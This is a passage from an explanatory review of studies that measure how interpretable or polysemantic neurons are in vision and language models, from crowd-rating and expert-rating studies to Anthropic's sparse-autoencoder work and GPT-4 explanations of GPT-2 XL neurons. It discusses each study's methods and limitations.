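Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. The network averages all fell in a middling range, with most of the variation among the very best and very worst networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores. This extends the 2023 finding that scale doesn't help, and it is based on every neuron in each network (except those whose activation never changed) instead of a sample of about 84.

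DreamSim scores how similar images look, without using an explicit rule or identifying a concept, and its choices predict human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows. This makes it more plausible that people also often solve the test by resemblance.

The machine might be somewhat more sensitive to second meanings than people are, because it averages over all the references. As a made-up example, suppose two images have a similarity of 0.6 if they share a concept and 0.2 if they don't. With a divisor of 0.16, a neuron with one concept would score 0.92, and a neuron split equally between two would score 0.78. But a monosemantic neuron whose images looked less alike could also score 0.78, so the score can't identify polysemantic neurons either.

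### Crowd ratings beyond the strongest images

A more demanding test checks whether a written explanation of a neuron, such as "lizard", matches the neuron's activations on all images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations*. Each worker saw one explanation and 15 images and selected the images that contained the concept. The researchers then estimated the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset.

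Earlier crowd studies tested only whether a description fitted a neuron's strongest images, which takes far fewer labels. The first version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) estimated that labelling every image for one explanation would cost about $600. A small random sample works poorly because most concepts are rare, so it may contain no images of a lizard, for example. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to guess where the concept appears, and sampled images more often if they were likely to affect the correlation. To correct for this, they gave those images less weight, so an image ten times as likely to be sampled counted a tenth as much. This method reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

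Crowd workers also make mistakes. In a trial with five neurons and clear concepts, their answers differed from the ImageNet labels about 13% of the time, though some of those labels are themselves wrong or ambiguous. This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, a typical worker would correctly select 87 of them and wrongly select 1,287 other images.

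Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by collecting several ratings per image and using Bayes' rule to combine them with a prior probability that the concept is present. Suppose the prior is 5% and each worker is wrong 13% of the time. If all three workers say the concept is present, the probability that it is present is 94%. If only two of the three say so, the probability is 26%, although a majority vote would have counted the concept as present.

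The final study tested five ways of generating explanations on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Three workers rated each of 180 images for every explanation. The best method, limited to one concept per neuron, had an average correlation of 0.18 in ResNet-50 and 0.25 in the transformer when SigLIP supplied the prior. With the same fixed prior for every image, these fell to 0.13 and 0.10. The choice of prior matters a lot, but the correlations are low either way, since even 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

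People could predict ResNet-50 neurons fairly well from extreme images, but a single concept describes such neurons poorly over the full range of responses. Polysemanticity would explain this. The earlier finding that weighted sums of several concepts reach a correlation of 0.38 also suggests polysemanticity, although a model, not people, supplied the labels in that test. But the poor fit may also be due to bad explanations. And a yes-or-no label can't capture that a neuron responds more strongly to some lizards than to others, so the correlation could be well below 1 even for a neuron that responds only to lizards.

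## Human rating of language-model neurons from their strongest inputs

People can read the pieces of text that activate a language-model neuron most strongly and look for a shared pattern. Two studies did this with ordinary language models. In 2021, experts found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, while in 2022, raters at Anthropic could interpret only about 35% of neurons. These results don't contradict each other, because the raters were answering different questions.

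### A pattern in every neuron

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They describe each neuron as a memory with a key (its input weights) and a value (its output weights). A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of its 4,096 neurons' values, each multiplied by the neuron's activation, plus a constant. The key therefore determines which texts activate the neuron, and the value determines what the neuron adds to the output.

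They tested what activates the neurons as follows:

1. They randomly chose 10 neurons from each layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536.
2. They split the training text into sentences and calculated each neuron's activation on every prefix, meaning the sentence up to a given word. "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".
3. For each neuron, one expert (a graduate student in language processing) read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.
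4. The expert described every pattern that occurred in at least 3 of the 25 and noted which prefixes contained it. One prefix could contain several patterns.
5. The expert also marked each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a repeated topic.

The experts found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. That is about 16 to 20 of the 25 prefixes per neuron, so if the patterns didn't overlap, each would cover about five prefixes on average.

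Three matching prefixes can easily occur by chance when the pattern is a common topic. Geva and colleagues argue that a pattern would be unlikely to repeat three times in randomly drawn sentences, which is true of a rare word. If a word ends one prefix in 1,000, the chance that it ends at least 3 of 25 random prefixes is about 2 in a million. But if a tenth of the sentences were about sport, the chance that at least 3 of 25 random sentences were about sport would be 46%. An expert who is free to notice any topic will sometimes find one by chance, and Geva and colleagues don't report showing the experts random prefixes as a check. Still, chance is unlikely to explain most of the patterns, since many are as specific as prefixes ending with "substitutes".

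Shallow patterns dominate layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones become more common from layer 10 onwards. One neuron in layer 13, for example, responds to text that breaks off partway through a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until". To check this trend without relying on the experts, Geva and colleagues deleted a word from the top 50 prefixes of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last word changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect of deleting the last word was smaller in the upper layers. This fits the idea that neurons in the lower layers often respond to a particular final word.

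The study also tested whether each neuron's output fits its inputs, by comparing the token that the neuron's value scores highest with the token that actually followed its strongest prefix. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, against 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons therefore help predict what comes after their pattern, but the test found no match for the great majority.

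### One rule for 80% of the firings

The 35% figure comes from the Softmax Linear Units study. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reduce polysemanticity by changing the nonlinear function in the model. The usual function treats each neuron separately, whereas theirs makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, giving much larger shares to larger numbers. SoLU leaves the list (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It therefore weakens a feature spread over four neurons much more than a feature that depends on one.

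With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread.

The researchers trained an ordinary model and a SoLU model at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. They added 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

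Three of the authors rated the neurons without being told which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with shades of red showing how strongly the neuron fired on each token. The rater had one to two minutes to look for a single rule or category that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. Both "the word 'apple'" and "any phrase relating to music" would count.

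| Model | Neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | About 35% |
| SoLU, 1 to 40 layers | About 60% |
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 33% |
| SoLU, 64 layers | 42% |
| 16 layers, normalisation without SoLU | About halfway between ordinary and SoLU |

The ordinary models had about the same share of interpretable neurons at every size. SoLU's advantage shrank sharply at 64 layers, where the gap of 9 percentage points amounts to only about five neurons and could be due to sampling error. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the advantage shrank, but they suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people are less likely to recognise in a minute or two. If so, some of the 67% of neurons that failed in the ordinary 64-layer model might pass if raters had more time.

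### The raters' different standards

The 35% average combines widely differing ratings. One rater judged about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, and the other two judged about 40% interpretable. All three put the SoLU models at about 60%.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the low figure to that rater's higher standard and reluctance to ignore small activations. They add that SoLU's benefit might be larger under a stricter definition, but they hesitate to draw strong conclusions from one rater.

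If that rater had been stricter in general, their figure for SoLU should have been lower too. The remark about small activations fits the numbers better. SoLU shrinks activations that are small compared with the others in the layer, and the raters saw the activations as they were before normalisation enlarged them again. A SoLU neuron's snippets would therefore have had fewer faint highlights for a strict rater to object to. In an ordinary model, those faint highlights may be the only visible sign of a second meaning, so the two more lenient raters weren't necessarily closer to the truth.

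Elhage and colleagues don't report how often two raters agreed on the same neuron, so some of the gap could come from the raters having seen different neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, notes that there were only three raters and calls for repeating the study with a larger sample. Geva and colleagues had only one expert per neuron, so they couldn't measure agreement between raters.

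### One neuron that passes both tests

Geva and colleagues publish all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, so one can apply both tests to it. The expert recorded two patterns:

- 21 prefixes end with the word "press", as in "The player is able to press".
- 4 prefixes relate to the press or news. Three of these also end with "press".

The remaining three prefixes fit neither pattern. This neuron clearly has at least one pattern, and "ends with the word 'press'" covers 84% of the prefixes, so the neuron would probably also pass the 80% rule.

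It could still be polysemantic. In some of the prefixes, a player presses a button. In others, the word refers to journalists, and in one it is part of the name of a wrestling move, the Gorilla press. These uses count as one concept if concepts are defined by spelling, but as at least two if they are defined by meaning. Under Elhage and colleagues' instructions, a single word can count as a rule, which favours defining concepts by spelling.

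The neuron may also have another meaning that neither test would catch. Two of the three leftover prefixes end with "switched", which could be a coincidence or a sign of an unrelated concept. Two prefixes are too few for Geva and colleagues to count as a pattern, and the 80% rule lets a rater ignore up to five of the 25 prefixes.

Any neuron that passes the 80% rule also has at least one pattern, because 80% of 25 prefixes is 20 and a pattern needs only three. But a neuron can have a pattern and still fail the 80% rule. The next table applies both tests to some made-up neurons.

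| What the 25 strongest prefixes contain | At least one pattern? | One rule for 80%? | Polysemantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 about music, 5 about tax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 about music, 8 about tax, 8 about bridges | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 about knives, 8 about forks, 8 about spoons | Yes | Yes, if the rater thinks of "cutlery" | No, faceted |
| 3 about music, 22 with nothing in common | Yes | No | Unclear |
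| No three prefixes alike | No | No | Unclear |

A count of patterns therefore doesn't give a count of concepts. One expert might list three patterns for the cutlery neuron, and another might list one. Geva and colleagues' average of 3.6 patterns per neuron could come from polysemantic neurons, faceted neurons, or neurons like the one for "press", whose patterns partly overlap.

Their averages also say little about how many of the 160 neurons would pass the 80% rule. Suppose that a share q of them would pass. Each of these has a pattern covering at least 80% of its prefixes, and every other neuron has one covering at least 12% (3 of 25). So

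average coverage ≥ 0.80q + 0.12(1 − q)

q could be as high as 78% if average coverage is 65%, and as high as 100% if it is 80%. But q could be zero, for example if most neurons had four separate patterns of four or five prefixes each. The average of 3.6 patterns suggests that q is well below the upper limit, because a pattern that covers 20 of the 25 prefixes leaves room for only one more, unless the patterns overlap. A share of 35% would fit these data.

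A student project at Stanford shows that a neuron can have recognisable themes without having a single concept. In *Interpreting Transformers through Activation Sparsity*, Smalling and Saberi gave GPT-3.5 lists of tokens that activated neurons in the last layer of T5. They selected 298 neurons that were among the ten most active in their layer between 1% and 2% of the time. GPT-3.5 found themes for 117 of them (39%), but Smalling and Saberi report that these were "almost always polysemantic". One responded to both immunology and photosynthesis. GPT-3.5 is a fairly weak model, and its instructions encouraged lists by giving "mostly Italian food and infrastructure" as an example of a good answer. The 39% is therefore closer to the share of neurons with "at least one pattern" than to the share with "one rule for 80%".

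### Other differences between the two studies

More than the tests changed between 2021 and 2022. Elhage and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues' work and mention hearing from other researchers who found language-model neurons hard to interpret. They say it is unclear how much of this difficulty comes from the models, the methods or the definition of interpretability.

In early layers, for example, Elhage and colleagues made almost no progress in understanding neurons in ordinary models despite considerable effort, whereas Geva and colleagues' experts readily found patterns. Both could be right if an early neuron responds to several unrelated words. An expert would list each repeated word as a shallow pattern, but someone looking for one rule would find none that covered them all. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers of Pythia behave this way.

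The raters also saw different material. Each prefix in Geva and colleagues' study showed only one strong firing and ended there. Anthropic's snippets continued for paragraphs and also showed weaker firings, so raters had more chances to notice something that didn't fit.

The models and texts also differed. Wikipedia articles often share stock phrases, which might make patterns easier to spot than in the broader mix of web pages and books that Anthropic used. Applying both tests to the same neurons would show how much of the gap comes from the tests alone, but no one has done this.

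### What Anthropic later said about the metric

Both studies looked only at strong activations, a tiny part of a neuron's activity. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. The average neuron is therefore active on at least a tenth of the prefixes in the training text, or roughly 10 million, of which the experts saw 25.

This is a particular problem for SoLU, because the normalisation that restored its performance can also enlarge the small activations that SoLU had suppressed. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network was using these small activations to keep features that didn't line up with single neurons. One of them examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand of its inputs by whether they fitted that description. Many more of the inputs that activated it weakly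 were unrelated after the normalisation than before it. The sorting wasn't blind, and Elhage and colleagues describe the experiment as informal.

In a note written after publication, Elhage and colleagues doubted that a neuron's strong activations are a good guide to the rest of its behaviour, "at least once one begins trying to optimize for large activations to be monosemantic". They concluded that the metric is probably a poor guide to designing models with monosemantic neurons, and later examined the full range of activations. They still thought clear top activations could show that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others.

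Because of the quoted condition, the caveat applies most directly to the 60% for SoLU, which was an attempt to make strong activations cleaner. The ordinary models weren't designed for that, so their 35% may be less misleading, but it still isn't the share of monosemantic neurons.

### More recent models

The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU models uncommon, so the results for ordinary models are more relevant to the systems people use.

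The most comparable recent rating comes from *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). It covers 50 randomly selected neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, an openly available Google model with 26 layers. For each neuron, one author read the ten texts that activated it most, from a collection of 200 million tokens, and classified the neuron as superficial (a word, digit or punctuation mark), conceptual (a topic or sentiment, for example) or uninterpretable.

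The same person rated features from two kinds of added network, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict the layer's output from its input.

| What the author rated | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Interpretable share |
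|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 28% |
| Neurons, counting only the most active ones on each token | 9 | 9 | 32 | 36% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 | 30% |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 | 54% |

The 28% is much closer to Anthropic's 35% than to Geva and colleagues' 100%, even though Ye and colleagues build on the idea of neurons as key-value memories. This suggests that the rating standard matters more than the age of the model. A neuron with a few matching texts could count as having a pattern by the 2021 standard and as having "no clear activation pattern" by the 2025 one. However, none of the three categories fits a neuron with two clear but unrelated patterns, so the remaining 72% could include neurons that the rater partly understood.

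The interpretable share depended on the choice of neurons too. Ye and colleagues also classified 50 neurons whose output weights closely matched those of a transcoder feature, and 50 without a close match. The interpretable share was 46% in the matched group and 18% in the unmatched group. Only 5.7% of the layer's neurons had a close match by their criterion, so a study that selected such neurons would overestimate the interpretable share of the whole layer.

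Ye and colleagues hid the origin of each item from the rater, but this didn't work well for neurons. When asked to guess, the rater correctly identified 86% of the ordinary neurons from the size and variability of their activations. Anthropic's raters might also sometimes have guessed which kind of neuron they were looking at, because SoLU changes how many small activations a neuron has and the raters had worked on the models themselves. Elhage and colleagues don't report checking this.

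A newer type of test also includes inputs that should not activate the neuron, which Anthropic's raters mostly didn't see. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the strongest inputs, then used it to classify 20 new texts, 10 of which activated the neuron. Average accuracy was 86.6%, which is 43% higher than for an ordinary model with similar performance. Accuracy for the ordinary model must therefore have been about 61%, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

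This test would detect a neuron that fires for only some instances of its supposed pattern, as long as the texts that don't activate it include the other instances. It is less likely to detect a second meaning at low activations, because active texts were more likely to be chosen if they activated the neuron strongly. The description could also list two unrelated concepts and still predict the neuron's activation on both.

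## Ratings from several datasets and from the whole activation range

A rater who reads a neuron's strongest inputs sees text from one dataset and only the top of the neuron's activation range. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) compared inputs from several datasets. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one dataset but showed a rater examples from the whole activation range. In both studies, neurons were much less consistent than they appeared from the strongest inputs in a single dataset.

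### The same neuron on four corpora

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents text as vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it on four datasets: Wikipedia, books, questions from Quora, and questions paired with sentences that might answer them.

For each neuron examined in a corpus, two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences with the highest activation. As controls, they also looked at the top ten sentences for random directions (weighted mixtures of all the neurons) and at randomly chosen sentences.

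| How the researchers chose the sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 80% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The paper reports 25 neurons, but this is the sum of 5, 8, 6 and 6 from the four corpora, so a neuron that appeared in two corpora counts twice. With so few sets, the sampling error is about 8 percentage points, too large for the gap between 80% and 82% to be meaningful.

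Most neurons seemed to have a meaning within a single corpus, but that meaning usually changed from one corpus to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora. A neuron with one stable meaning would have had only one. If 80% of sets have a single pattern, even a neuron seen in all four corpora would average only about 3.2 patterns before removing duplicates, so few of the patterns can have been repeats.

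They also looked for tokens whose frequency changed steadily in one direction as a neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of the neuron–token pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora.

### Why a random direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion. One is that annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there, as they did in 14% of the random sets. This can't account for much of the 80% of neuron sets in which they reported a pattern. If they also saw a false pattern in 14% of the neuron sets that had no real one, about 77% of all the neuron sets had a real pattern.

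Another explanation is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English sentences. Quora, for example, consists of questions, so a neuron that responds to both health questions and descriptions of battles would look like a health neuron there.

The remaining explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic or style, even if the direction doesn't represent anything. In another corpus, different sentences are furthest in that direction, so the annotators see a different pattern.

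Finding 2.5 patterns therefore doesn't show that BERT stores 2.5 concepts in the neuron, since a direction with no meaning of its own would give the same result as a polysemantic neuron. For this reason, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that track a concept everywhere from those that track it only within one dataset or one small region of the space.

Random directions did much worse in the rotation experiment on AlexNet, matching 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did. One likely reason is that Bolukbasi and colleagues' "neurons" seem to be coordinates of BERT's embedding space, not the direct outputs of a nonlinear function, so there was less reason to expect them to differ from random directions. The AlexNet test also scored each direction on the whole dataset, whereas the BERT annotators saw ten sentences.

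I therefore take the BERT result as a warning about ratings based on a few top examples from one corpus, not as an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic. The warning applies directly to the ratings from Geva and colleagues, whose experts read only Wikipedia.

### How a second meaning hides below the peak

A broad corpus solves only part of the problem, because one concept can crowd out another at the top of the range. Suppose that a neuron responds to legal text with an average activation of 5 and to recipes with an average of 3, and that its activations vary around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the two kinds of text are equally common, then at activation x

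(legal text) / (recipes) = e^(2x − 8)

The table gives the share of legal text at different activations, for this case and for a corpus with ten times as many recipes.

| Activation | Legal text, if equally common | Legal text, if recipes are ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 6 | 98% | 85% |
| 5 | 88% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 12% | 1% |

In the last column, recipes cause most of the neuron's activity, yet someone who read only examples with an activation of 7 would call it a legal neuron. Using more text of the same kind makes this worse, because the 20 strongest examples out of a billion tokens have higher activations than the 20 strongest out of a million, and the favoured concept is even more dominant at those activations.

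Bell curves are a reasonable assumption for some models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports activation distributions for 12 layers with almost no skew and a kurtosis between 3.2 and 3.9, compared with 3 for a bell curve. The paper also finds that different concepts occupy different parts of a neuron's range, with more overlap in less salient neurons. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) emphasizes the overlap more, citing an earlier finding that a neuron's categories do not fall into separate segments of its range. It adds that segments become more uniform as activation rises. The example above fits both descriptions, since the two concepts overlap heavily in the middle of the range and only the top belongs almost entirely to one concept.

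### Eleven intervals and a rubric

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic designed their rating to avoid what they considered a weakness of the company's earlier work, in which raters had found about 35% of ordinary neurons interpretable from their strongest inputs. They studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the layer's activations and tested whether the features were easier to interpret than the neurons.

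1. They divided the range from zero to the unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals, and sampled examples from the intervals uniformly. (A unit here is either a neuron or a feature.)
2. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, formed a single interpretation of the unit without knowing whether it was a neuron or a feature. He used examples from all the intervals and the output tokens that the unit made more likely.
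3. He then scored intervals separately against that interpretation.

In total he scored 412 intervals across 162 neurons and features, or about 2.5 intervals per unit. The rubric had five parts:

| What the rater scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any output tokens that didn't fit had clearly different effect sizes from those that did | 0 or 1 |
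| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a unit whose output tokens all fit has nothing to separate in the fourth part.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues describe features that score above 8 as quite interpretable, but call this standard very subjective.

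A median of 0 means that at least half of the neurons scored 0, so at most half can have scored above 8. Most neurons in the layer therefore can't be clean, but 35% of them could still pass. The result is consistent with the earlier figure, even though "0 against 12" sounds much worse than "35%".

A score of 0 also doesn't establish that a neuron is polysemantic. The paper's clearest example of a polysemantic neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A rater who accepted that list as an interpretation could have given it several points for confidence and fit. The zeros probably come from neurons for which Jermyn found no list or didn't think a list was good enough.

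Another neuron responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Bricken and colleagues treat it as polysemantic and point out that the mixture makes sense, because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so they can share a neuron without much confusion. But one could also say the neuron responds to one concept, "not English".

How often the neurons fire is stronger evidence that they aren't dedicated to narrow concepts. On random text, an average neuron's activation was zero 54% of the time, compared with 88% for a feature. A neuron that is active on nearly half of all tokens can't be reserved for anything as specific as Korean text, though many of these activations may be too small to matter.

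### Checking the interpretation against the output

Bricken and colleagues also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each unit and use it to predict the unit's activations. Their method follows one that OpenAI developed for GPT-2 XL, but uses test examples from across the activation range. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

They then tested whether the same explanation predicts a unit's effect on the model's output. They showed Claude 100 tokens, half of them random and half from among those whose probability the unit increased most, excluding the top ten because Claude had used them to write the explanation. For each token, Claude judged whether it would plausibly come next after the unit fired.

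Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. If it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew the answer for 48% of the tokens in the feature test and 16% in the neuron test. The medians in the paper's appendix are 74% for features and 53% for neurons, so the explanation was almost useless for half of the neurons, and a minority of neurons with higher scores must have raised the average.

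The check isn't fully independent, since Claude had seen a unit's top ten tokens. It is valuable because a score based on activations alone can be high for features that don't reflect anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained another sparse autoencoder on the result. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score for predicted activations than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features fired for a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them trivial to explain and predict. On the output check, these features scored 50%, as expected if they had no sensible effect on the next token.

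### What the rubric, the rater and the model contribute

A neuron's score on the rubric depends on whether it represents a single concept, but also on whether its interpretation is specific and its effects on the output are sensible. Most definitions of monosemantic don't require the last two. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, objects to this kind of mixing, arguing that firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role are different criteria, and that a unit can meet one and fail another.

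Output tokens contribute at most 3 of the 14 points, and specificity at most another 3. A neuron that responded perfectly to one very broad concept but had a messy effect on the output could therefore score no more than 8, just short of "quite interpretable". It would score 0 only if the messy output tokens had prevented Jermyn from forming an interpretation at all. The extra criteria may explain some middling scores, but probably not the median.

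Sampling equally from each interval also gives strong activations more weight than their frequency would. Suppose that a neuron's activations tail off exponentially and average a tenth of the maximum. About 60% of them would fall in the lowest interval and only 1% in the top six, but equal sampling gives the lowest interval 9% of the weight and the top six 55%. The test is still much less dominated by the peak than reading the top 20 examples. Favouring strong activations is defensible because in a one-layer model a larger activation has a larger effect on the output. EleutherAI, a research group, later sampled from deciles instead, so that each tenth of the activating examples counts equally.

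Relying on a single rater is a more serious limitation. The raters in Anthropic's earlier study applied different standards, and nobody knows how strict Jermyn was by comparison. He also co-wrote a paper whose main claim was that features are more interpretable than neurons. Hiding the labels helps, but units that fire on half of all tokens look different from units that fire rarely. He may often have guessed which were neurons, as Ye and colleagues' rater did. Bias probably didn't produce the whole difference, though, because the output check used Claude's answers, which could be marked automatically.

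The model is tiny, and its 512 neurons had to handle all the text in the Pile, from court opinions to computer code. A larger model would have more neurons for the same text, but size made little difference to the ordinary models that Elhage and colleagues tested.

Bricken and colleagues give another reason to doubt that more room would solve the problem. They trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, so that features couldn't be spread over combinations of neurons, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token:

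- If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. This shows that a shortage of neurons isn't the only possible cause of polysemanticity, but we can't infer from it how common such neurons should be in a large model.

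### Neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, halfway through the model. They compared the resulting features with neurons from the earlier layers.

Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found the neurons significantly less interpretable, "typically activating in multiple unrelated contexts". Taken literally, this means most of the neurons were polysemantic. But they give no count or cut-off, so one can't turn the remark into a percentage.

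Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also explained 100 random neurons and 100 random features and predicted their activations. The features again scored significantly higher on average. In a further test, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the texts that activated each unit matched the unit's description, and the features were more specific than the neurons in the previous layer.

One number from this study is easy to misread. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. That is good evidence that the autoencoder found something other than single neurons, but it says very little about whether the neurons are polysemantic. The autoencoder had about a million features. If the earlier layers had 200,000 neurons and every one of them matched a different feature perfectly, about 80% of the features would still have no match. (The 200,000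 is made up, as Anthropic doesn't disclose the model's size.)

Features also become less specific at lower activations. The best-known feature in the study responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical forum post, points out that the median text activating this feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) finds that the most interpretable features stay consistent throughout their range, while the others become much less interpretable towards the bottom.

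Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker matches. A low activation may represent low confidence or a related idea, or the autoencoder may have learned a slightly wrong direction. The first two reasons could also apply to neurons. So unrelated-looking text at the bottom of a neuron's range isn't proof of a second meaning, and a strict test of the whole range would probably count many features as polysemantic too. The finding that neurons are worse than features is more secure than any estimate of the share of polysemantic neurons derived from these studies.

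*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) accepts that learned features score higher than neurons on standard tests, but finds that many transcoder features are single neurons "in disguise". At least some neurons must therefore be about as easy to interpret as the features that researchers use to replace them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) criticizes recent work on circuits, the chains of units that produce a given output, for not using neurons as a baseline. It recommends explaining as much as possible with neurons before turning to learned features.

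## Explanation-and-simulation scores for GPT-2 XL neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and test an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. The average score was about 0.15, where 1 is perfect, and about 0.6% of neurons scored at least 0.8. Neither figure measures the share of neurons that are monosemantic or polysemantic, because a neuron with two meanings can score 1 and a neuron with one meaning can score close to 0.

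### How the method works

1. The researchers ran tens of thousands of 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation next to each. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. They then gave GPT-4 only this explanation and some new excerpts, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. This is the simulation.
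4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

(Accounts of the numbers differ. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give 60,000 excerpts, of which GPT-4 saw the top five. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a class, give 50,000 and the top 20.)

In an example from *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to Explain AI"), a set of National Taiwan University lecture slides, GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". Given this explanation and the text "if their applications are executed properly", GPT-4 predicted a high activation of 9 for the last token. The slides present this explanation, which scored 0.42, as successful.

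The choice of test excerpts affects the score a lot. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), each score comes from ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Random excerpts alone would often be useless, because if the neuron never fires in them, there is nothing to predict. Five excerpts contain 320 tokens, so a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of firing in any of them.

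Atkinson and Feucht give a further reason for including the top excerpts. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and Bills and colleagues wanted to see how well their method would work if polysemanticity were not a problem. The score therefore leaves out some second meanings by design.

Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding score, which replaces the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones:

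ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is how much the model's next-token predictions change when the neuron's real activations are replaced with simulated ones, and D(mean) is how much they change when the neuron always outputs its average activation. The ablation score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change the predictions as much as the average activation does. Computing this score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

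### The scores across the network

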